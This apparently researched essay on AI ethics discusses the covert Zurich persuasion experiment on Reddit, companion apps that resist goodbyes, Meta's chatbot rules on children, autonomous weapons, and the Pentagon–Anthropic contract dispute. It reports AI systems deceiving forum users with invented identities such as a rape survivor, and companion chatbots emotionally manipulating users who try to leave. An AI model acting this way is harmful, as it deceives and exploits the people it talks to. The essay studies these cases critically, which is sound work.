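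According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. For the personalised method, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For every post, the software generated 16 possible replies and ran a knockout tournament to choose one. A researcher checked that the chosen reply was not harmful, and an account posted it after a delay so that the speed would not look suspicious.

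| Method | What the model worked from | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | Training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments were much more persuasive than human ones, but tailoring them to people's guessed traits made little difference. Personalised and generic replies differed by 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The researchers therefore profiled people for almost no gain in persuasion, though they couldn't have known this beforehand.

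They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because somebody later deleted them. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would still have been 6% or 7%, more than twice the human figure, assuming the three groups were of similar size.

In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. They listed some of the characters the software had played, including a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment in which the software wrote as a man who had been raped at 15 by a 22-year-old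 woman.

Such inventions were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments (The Decoder puts the total at 1,783), from 33 accounts. About 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or being a survivor of something, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which the software did not have. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the comments and the researchers checked only samples.

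The released comments don't show which method produced them, so outsiders can't tell how many deltas went to comments with invented life stories. The researchers' measure of how well AI argues may partly reflect how readily people believe a stranger who says he was raped.

### What the ethics committee reviewed

A researcher at the university submitted the plan to an ethics committee in April 2024. It was one of four proposed studies and the only one that involved bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media for its follow-up, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with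 the platform's rules.

The advice was good but not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules anyway. They still wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. The moderators add that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. Whoever wrote the profiling model's instructions evidently understood that consent mattered, because they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy.

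The moderators first heard of the experiment in March, after it had ended. They complained to the university and asked it to apologise, tighten oversight and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

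The university later said that the researchers were responsible for the study because the lead researcher had left the university in September 2024, before the study began. By this account, the study relied on approval from an institution that no longer employed its lead researcher.

### Whether better rules would have fixed it

The legality of the experiment is disputed. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the site's user agreement prohibited it. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that profiling the users might have broken privacy law, but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case. The experiment is therefore not a clear example of a lawful system, and it also lacked transparency. To test whether legal compliance and technical reliability are enough to make AI ethical, we have to imagine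 a version without these faults.

Even if Reddit had allowed bots and the law had allowed the profiling, the lies would still be a problem. A forum member who answered the bot posing as a rape survivor by describing their own abuse would still have confided in a fictional character. The purpose, to learn how persuasive AI is, was legitimate, so the objection is to the means, and better software would not weaken that objection.

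If each comment had carried a label saying that AI wrote it, readers would have known that the personas were invented, and anyone who didn't want to debate with software could have ignored the comment. If the researchers had also asked permission to read people's old posts, little of the objection would remain. But they said that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". Concealment was part of the method, so anyone who proposes to fix the study by removing it is conceding the objection.

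A labelled bot can still overwhelm someone with references they have no time to check. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters of the bots' comments cited outside sources such as studies or laws, a far higher share than is usual for human comments on the forum.

The researchers argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That is hard to reconcile with one of the moderators' examples, in which a comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The moderators also objected to more than the content of the comments, describing the forum as "a decidedly human space". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, who researches online communities at Cornell University, asking whether people would still trust that they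 weren't debating with bots. Losing that trust affects even members who never read any of the comments.

### Whether the findings justified the method

The researchers' main defence was that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. Propagandists could run similar accounts without telling anyone, and platforms need to know how well such accounts would work. In most earlier studies, participants were paid to talk to a chatbot and knew they were being observed. The researchers doubted that those results would hold in real life.

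Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a large difference between persuasion in a set conversation and persuasion in everyday use. They built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 people used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

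The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a broader scale of three questions, the quiet method had a small but measurable effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

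This was partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten of the people in the quiet group never saw it mentioned. The effect on those whom the arguments did reach can be estimated as

effect on everyone assigned / increase in the share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity does not fully explain the difference. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark persuades people less than a long discussion.

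Their study supports the Zurich team's doubts about artificial experiments but undermines its excuse for not getting consent. It was a field experiment that used covert persuasion, but the participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's story used an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok to describe the principle behind such designs. If researchers can't reveal a particular secret without ruining the study, they can still ask people whether they accept secrets of that kind.

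Other researchers have studied riskier forms of persuasion with permission. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part without learning whether their partner was a human or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers told participants they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate, then corrected the false claims before participants left. OpenAI has tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview without posting there.

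None of these studies completely replaces the Zurich experiment. Members of r/changemyview are looking for a political argument, unlike people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday, so Velez and colleagues' small effect tells us little about the forum. Volunteers may also be more suspicious than people who don't know a study is going on. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so the researchers may have had no acceptable way to learn exactly what they wanted to know. Medical researchers are often in that position too, and they don't secretly give experimental drugs to patients who might refuse them.

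### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. Users can close an app without saying goodbye, but in logs from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

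The researchers had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The audit doesn't prove that the companies planned these replies. They could have come from the human writing that language models learn from, which includes many examples of clingy lovers, or from users, who create many of the characters on Character.ai. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid the problem. The other five make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason not to fix it.

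To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply, chosen at random, was either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

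| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Likelihood of quitting the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

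The most effective line, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", was also one of the mildest. It kept people about 80 seconds longer than a polite farewell did. The effect is small, but an app can repeat it every day with millions of people.

The line about one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while the more aggressive lines made them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One user, after the chatbot Jessie role-played grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

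### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's influential *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They distinguish it from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, and from coercion, which leaves them without an acceptable choice. In their view, manipulation takes away some of people's control over their decisions because it steers them without their understanding what is happening.

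The Zurich experiment fits this account well. Forum members could examine the arguments, but they could not discount the life stories because they didn't know the stories were fictional.

The companion apps fit the account less well, because a plea not to leave is made openly and people in the experiment recognised the pressure. One told Jessie that the message was "a little creepy". A defender of the account could answer that the company's interest is hidden, since users may not realise that it profits when they stay. But if the app displayed a notice explaining this before every goodbye, the plea would still seem manipulative and might still work.

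Robert Noggle defended a rival account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On his view, a person manipulates someone by trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. A mother who tells her adult son that he is killing her by moving out, when she knows he has every right to go, manipulates him even if he sees what she is doing. This account explains the companion apps better. Nobody has reason to feel guilty about leaving a program, and the curiosity is misplaced too, because the software has no secret to share when it produces the line about one more thing.

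A different difficulty with Noggle's account is that it depends on what the manipulator believes. Under it, a cult recruiter who sincerely thinks that outsiders ought to be terrified isn't manipulating them when he terrifies them. Software may have no beliefs, so the question has to be about the people who run it. If the clingy replies appeared by accident, nobody manipulated anyone at first. That excuse is much weaker once a company has seen the audit and left the replies in place.

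The invented rape survivor is wrong on both accounts, so the choice between them matters mainly for the apps and for the remedy. If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosure is enough to stop it, but if it works by producing feelings that the situation doesn't justify, people can know about it and still need protection.

Consent can help justify some of these cases. An adult who asks for a jealous, dramatic companion, and can turn the jealousy off, has chosen the experience, as people choose to watch a sad film. Accepting an app's general terms is not enough, because agreeing to chat with Jessie does not include agreeing to have a goodbye ignored.

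### Advertising and satisfied customers

Companies could reply that advertisers have always played on people's emotions. De Freitas and colleagues mention websites where visitors can decline an offer only by clicking a button that says "No, I like paying full price". Velez and colleagues note that their quiet chatbot had an effect comparable to that of campaign advertisements, which few people want to ban.

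This reply works for open persuasion, since viewers know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. It doesn't defend the Zurich researchers, because a charity that paid actors to pose as rape survivors on a forum would face the same complaint. For the companion apps, the comparison may show only that some advertising is manipulative too. Unlike a poster, a companion app can also respond to a person who has just said that they want to stop.

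Another reply is that people like these apps, and many clearly do. Earlier work by De Freitas and other researchers found that companion apps can relieve loneliness, which is a serious benefit for someone with nobody else to talk to. But that benefit comes from the conversation, which an app can provide while still letting people leave when they say goodbye. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the line about one more thing made users more curious but did not change how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

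Companies might add that customers will punish an app that goes too far, but a company that follows its customers' reactions would probably drop only the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. The ratings in the table show that people disliked the grabbing and the pleading, and users of Velez and colleagues' quiet chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, the line that kept people longest did not make them any more likely to quit.

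### Children and the new laws

In August 2025, Reuters described a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot replies the company considered acceptable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters story in Global News. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* reports that they also allowed a chatbot to call a child's body "a work of art", though acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal, according to the document.

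Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. It called their inclusion an error, as US Senator Markey noted in a letter urging the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. If it was an error, several departments had failed to catch it. Meta's reviewers approved the rules even though they had the power to stop them, unlike the Zurich committee, which gave sensible advice it could not enforce.

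A child can't validly consent to these conversations, and a parent can't consent on the child's behalf. The conversations are therefore unacceptable even though a chatbot that followed these rules would have worked as its makers specified, and even if the children knew it was software. They would still be unacceptable if the law clearly permitted them, which approval by a company's lawyers doesn't show.

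Two American states, New York and California, now have laws on companion chatbots in force. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. When a company knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind them to take breaks, and to take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. That last requirement could still allow a chatbot to have a romantic conversation with a child, as long as it did neither of those things.

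The European Union goes further by banning some AI systems that use manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause or threaten significant harm. It would be hard to show that 80 extra seconds of chat meets that standard. The American reminders would help someone who had begun to think Jessie was a person, but the people in the experiment knew from the start that she was an AI and still wanted to hear the "one more thing".

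## Autonomous weapons that obey the laws of war

Deceiving strangers on a forum needs a special excuse, but soldiers may lawfully kill strangers in war. Anyone who objects to an autonomous weapon therefore has to explain why it is worse for a machine to select the target than for a soldier to, particularly if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has switched it on. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The weapon fires when what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or movement, matches a stored description of a type of target. It need not use AI, so a landmine counts, as does a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Apart from mines,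 armies have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can call off an attack, and weapons that target people are a much harder case.

### The rules for attackers

The laws of war include three main rules about attacks:

- Distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, except while those civilians are taking part in the fighting, or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
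- Proportionality in attack. Attackers must hold back if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution. Attackers must do what they feasibly can to spare civilians, such as checking the target, giving a warning or choosing a different weapon.

Proportionality in the laws of war differs from the four-step test that courts use for interferences with rights. It doesn't count the death of an enemy soldier as a harm, and an army need not try to capture him first, so it may lawfully bomb him in his sleep. Under human rights law, police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police could end up using weapons designed for war, which would probably break that stricter rule.

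These laws bind people, not machines, so a weapon obeys them only in the sense that its user can rely on its strikes being lawful. Suppose an army has a machine that no treaty forbids and that meets all three rules at least as well as its soldiers do. The machine recognises a surrender, holds its fire when too many civilians are near, and delays a strike if waiting would make them safer.

### Arkin's argument for using them

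Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has helped develop such systems, thinks they could behave better than soldiers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow sets out Arkin's reasons in *Robots and respect* (2016). Robots don't get frightened or angry, and they may have better sensors and combine information faster. They can also take more risks to be sure of a target. At a checkpoint, for example, a robot can let a car that might contain a bomb come close enough to see the children in the back, when a nervous soldier might already have fired.

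Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who often behave badly, rather than ideal ones. If robots would do the job as well as soldiers and kill fewer civilians, commanders may even have a duty to use them, because the rule of precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons.

Sparrow objects that the right standard for protecting civilians is perfection. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. That is true of the soldier, but a commander has to choose between the two rates. In a campaign against 1,000 combatants, they would mean 200 or 300 civilian deaths, and if she can't get the number to zero, she has a strong reason to choose 200.

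Sparrow replies that this reasoning is consequentialist, since it is based only on the number of deaths. But people who believe in moral constraints can also care how much risk they impose on others. Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the weapons on those grounds in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They think an army could use some robots and still distribute the risks of war fairly. It would presumably be unfair for an army to use robots to protect its own troops while exposing villagers to more danger.

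### Faults that engineers could fix

In 2016 Sparrow thought robots were far from being able to follow the laws of war in a crowded city. They would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and even that wouldn't be enough where men carry guns as a matter of honour. An unconscious, wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. To judge proportionality, a robot would have to estimate how much an attack would help the war effort, which depends on what else the army could do and how the enemy would respond.

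Software has become much better at recognising objects and at reasoning since then, so Sparrow's doubts about feasibility are partly out of date. He had already accepted that machines might outperform people at finding submarines or enemy aircraft, where there are few civilians to mistake for targets. But an enemy will try to fool or hack a weapon, so it faces harder conditions in battle than in a laboratory.

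The ICRC's main argument against autonomous weapons that target people is also about unreliability. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a person can stop being a lawful target in the moment it takes to drop a rifle. This is a good reason to ban the weapons that armies are likely to build soon, but it doesn't apply to the machine in the test case, which would detect the dropped rifle.

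### Who answers for a death

The best-known philosophical objection is that nobody could be responsible for what the machine does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be expensive. If a pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could stand trial for the machine's attack:

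1. The programmers designed the machine to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
2. The commander sent the machine into battle, but it chose its own targets. Punishing her would be unfair because she didn't control the choice.
3. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to pity. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as bad as sending a soldier.

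Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin". Other philosophers call the absence of a responsible person a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to be fully responsible for it.

Simpson and Müller use this comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, is plainly responsible for the people those children killed. Adults who give weapons to somebody unfit to use them are responsible for what happens, as a driving instructor is if he lets a beginner drive alone. On this view, generals and politicians are responsible for unjust killings by the machines they deploy.

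This reply works well for reckless commanders but less well for a careful one who tested the machine thoroughly and had every reason to trust it. Simpson and Müller compare her case to a bridge collapse. If a driver caused it by taking a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, and we still build bridges. Public authorities have to decide how reliable a bridge must be, and Simpson and Müller want them to do the same for weapons.

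Sparrow's example also depends on the machine committing a war crime. The machine in the test case never bombs prisoners, so there is no crime for a court to try. But he also claims more broadly that somebody must answer even for lawful deaths, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why. The commander can tell them that their son was firing a mortar at a village and that she sent a machine to stop anyone doing so. She didn't know it would kill him in particular, but artillery officers usually don't know whom their shells will kill either.

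Sparrow could answer that mines show what is wrong with such killing, since nobody takes responsibility for who steps on one. But if a mine exploded only under soldiers who were still fighting, and became harmless when the war ended, much of the objection to mines would disappear. This suggests that people object to mines mainly because they kill farmers and children.

The responsibility gap is therefore a serious problem for unpredictable weapons but a small one for the machine in the test case. Some philosophers have proposed that even with unpredictable weapons, a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. The relatives could then hold somebody to account, though perhaps not somebody who deserved the punishment.

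### Judgement and the right reasons

Another objection is that the laws of war require a human being to judge each killing. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that the principles of distinction and proportionality, as well as the human rights to life and due process, implicitly require human judgement. He concluded that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has decided that the particular use is legitimate.

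If Asaro is right about the law, the test case is impossible, because a weapon that selects people by itself would be unlawful however well it performed. The ICRC agrees that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, but thinks they can sometimes do so when they switch the weapon on, provided they have considered every strike it might make. Considering every strike is feasible for a gun that defends a ship against missiles for an hour, but very difficult for a machine that searches a town for a week.

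A defender could say that the commander exercises judgement when she decides to trust the machine, just as she does when she trusts a sergeant. The ICRC would accept this only if she understood the weapon well enough to predict its effects, and it compares using a weapon whose workings are opaque to firing blind. But if the machine had made 100,000 correct decisions in similar towns, she would have better evidence about its next decision than about most sergeants'. The sergeant, unlike the machine, can exercise legal and moral judgement himself, so the objection has to be that this matters even when his decisions are worse than the machine's.

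Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended a view of this kind in 2015. They argued first that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. If so, we should expect machines to make mistakes, but the argument doesn't apply to a machine whose choices are as good as a person's. Their second argument applies even to a machine that makes all the right choices. They argued that it could not make them for the right reasons, because it has no moral reasons at all.

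The obvious reply is that missiles don't act for reasons either, and few people think that makes them worse than swords. The reasons that matter are those of the person who fires the missile. Michael Robillard makes a more general version of this reply in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He argues that it is incoherent to treat a machine as making real decisions but bearing no responsibility for them. On the Oxford Uehiro blog (2017), he writes that there are "no killer robots, just us", because the decisions belong to the people who designed and used the machine.

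Robillard is probably too quick to call the idea incoherent. A guard dog chooses whom to bite, in some sense, without having moral reasons or deserving blame, and an autonomous weapon might be more like the dog than a missile. But even then it isn't clear how much the lack of moral reasons matters. Suppose an army can send either a soldier who enjoys killing but never breaks a rule, or a decent one who sometimes panics and shoots at civilians. Most people would think worse of the first soldier, but civilians would be safer with him. Purves and his colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that the lack of moral reasons counts against the weapons, not that it outweighs everything else.

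### Respect, dignity and weapons that are evil in themselves

By 2016 Sparrow had a different objection, based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of the rules of war. Nagel held that even enemies must treat each other as persons, and that whatever one person deliberately does to another should express an attitude towards that person. A soldier who shoots a gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, and would have to treat him differently if he put up his hands. When a machine selects the gunner, no human being has that relationship with him. To Sparrow, this seems deeply disrespectful even if the machine has chosen the right target.

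He also points out the weakness in the argument. Its strongest version treats the robot as the killer, but if the robot is only a tool, the killer is whoever sent it, and that person may respect the enemy as much as a bomber pilot does. Critics of the argument make the same comparison with ordinary weapons, and add that if robots would spare more civilians, respect for those civilians is a reason to use them.

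Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. Spitting on a corpse is an insult only because people understand it as one, but soldiers still shouldn't do it. Similarly, if most people think that sending a machine to kill someone treats him as a pest, an army that does so insults its enemies. This is a real reason against the weapons, but conventions change, and many naval officers once thought submarines dishonourable. If autonomous weapons were safer for civilians, it would also be hard to justify a civilian's death to her family by saying that the safer weapon would have insulted enemy soldiers.

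Sparrow nevertheless concludes that the argument is strong enough to support a ban, on the grounds that autonomous weapons are "evil in themselves", meaning wrong to use whatever the target or the result. The law already bans some weapons that could satisfy the rule of distinction. In 1995, for example, states agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though an army could use them against enemy soldiers alone. That precedent shows that accuracy isn't enough to make a weapon acceptable. But it doesn't show that autonomous weapons belong in the same category as blinding lasers, because the lasers cause a distinctive injury, while a robot's bullet makes the same wound as a soldier's.

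People often put the objection in terms of human dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* gives one version, which is that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. Like the argument from respect, this does not depend on the machine making mistakes. But its defenders have to explain why being killed by the machine is worse than other deaths in war. A soldier who burns to death in a tank, or bleeds under rubble after a missile strike, does not die with dignity just because a human being chose the target.

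Defenders also say that critics should ask the people in danger what they prefer. Sparrow discusses the historian Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. People piloted those drones remotely, but civilians could also prefer autonomous weapons to ground operations. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the attackers are offering people a choice between two threats to their lives. He is right that preferring the lesser threat does not make the attack acceptable. But if an attack is justified on other grounds, it is hard to see how an army would respect the villagers' dignity by ignoring their preference. That preference is less relevant to enemy soldiers, on whose behalf critics usually make the dignity objection.

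### Mercy and easier wars

Some objections to autonomous weapons become stronger as the weapons improve. The Strategy Bridge article points out that people can feel mercy and choose not to kill even when the law allows it. Suppose a soldier finds an enemy conscript washing in a stream. The conscript is a lawful target, but some soldiers would let him go. A machine designed to attack every lawful target would kill him, and fewer people like him would escape as it got better at finding them.

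Engineers could program the machine to spare bathers, but they would have to think of such cases in advance and persuade the generals to accept each exception. Human soldiers can also be cruel when the law requires restraint, so it isn't obvious whether they or the machines would kill more people overall. Still, the example shows that the laws of war permit a lot of killing that a decent person might refuse to do.

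Sparrow is also concerned that governments will fight more wars if they can do so without losing soldiers. The total number of civilian deaths is

number of wars × average civilian deaths per war.

If robots halve the number of civilians killed each time force is used but more than double how often it is used, more civilians die, even though every attack may be lawful. This objection depends on the balance between the two effects, and nobody knows how large the overall effect would be. As Sparrow notes, it applies equally to remotely piloted drones, so it isn't specific to letting machines select targets.

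### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, a conference of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

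Most governments had wanted to go further. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand campaigned together for a binding agreement. They had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision.

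The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the weapons. China had proposed a ban in a 2022 working paper, but only on weapons with a combination of extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. That proposal would allow the machine in the test case if it had an off switch.

Russia's argument has some force against objections about unreliability, since a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful. It has no force against objections about respect or mercy, which concern killings that existing law permits. Russia also can't say that the world has considered these weapons and chosen to allow them, because under a consensus rule the lack of a ban may show only that some country objected to one.

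The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. One of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. It would also limit where and for how long these weapons operate, and require effective human supervision. The experts' draft text from July 2026 required human judgement and control but did not ban weapons that target people.

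A rule that a person must approve each target would answer Asaro's objection and largely satisfy Sparrow, because it would remove the function they object to. Adopting it would therefore mean conceding their point. Sparrow doubted in 2007 that armies would keep to such a rule for long. An enemy can jam the link to the operator, and a weapon that has to wait for permission may lose to one that doesn't. A treaty could reduce the pressure to abandon the rule if rivals also signed it and could verify each other's compliance. Until then, limits depend largely on individual governments and suppliers, such as Anthropic, which has refused to provide its models for fully autonomous weapons.

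The ICRC's proposal would ban the machine in the test case even if it never made a mistake, but would allow an autonomous weapon to sink a warship with 200 sailors on board. This makes sense if the main danger is that machines will kill the wrong people, since a warship is hard to confuse with anything civilian. But if the objection is that no machine should select human beings to die, it applies to the sailors as much as to a sentry on the shore.

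## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

Until countries agree on rules for autonomous weapons, suppliers can set their own limits in contracts. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the government responded by ordering federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

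The Pentagon's demand does not quite amount to claiming that legal compliance and technical reliability are enough to make AI ethical, since an official can think a lawful use would be wrong and still insist that the government should decide. But a supplier that agrees to the demand can rely only on the law and the customer's restraint to prevent wrongful uses.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

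Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the lawsuits, recounts the dispute in detail in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The military's terms let it use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those exclusions in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

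That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and it gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

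Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered to help with the handover. He also said that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. The statement is Anthropic's account of its own motives, and the company had a commercial interest both in looking principled and in keeping its customer.

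The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March he made the designation formal, relying on a memo by his negotiator, Emil Michael, that called Anthropic hostile. The following day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

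### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had insisted on excluding. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous critics, quotes OpenAI's explanation and disputes most of it.

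| OpenAI's safeguard | The critics' reply |
|---|---|
| The contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it. | Its first clause allows "all lawful purposes" without a date, so it may cover whatever becomes lawful later. |
| The models run only in the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. | Software in the cloud can steer a drone, just as a distant human pilot can. |
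| OpenAI's staff will be "in the loop". | An expert in national security law doubted that the military would allow this in sensitive work. |
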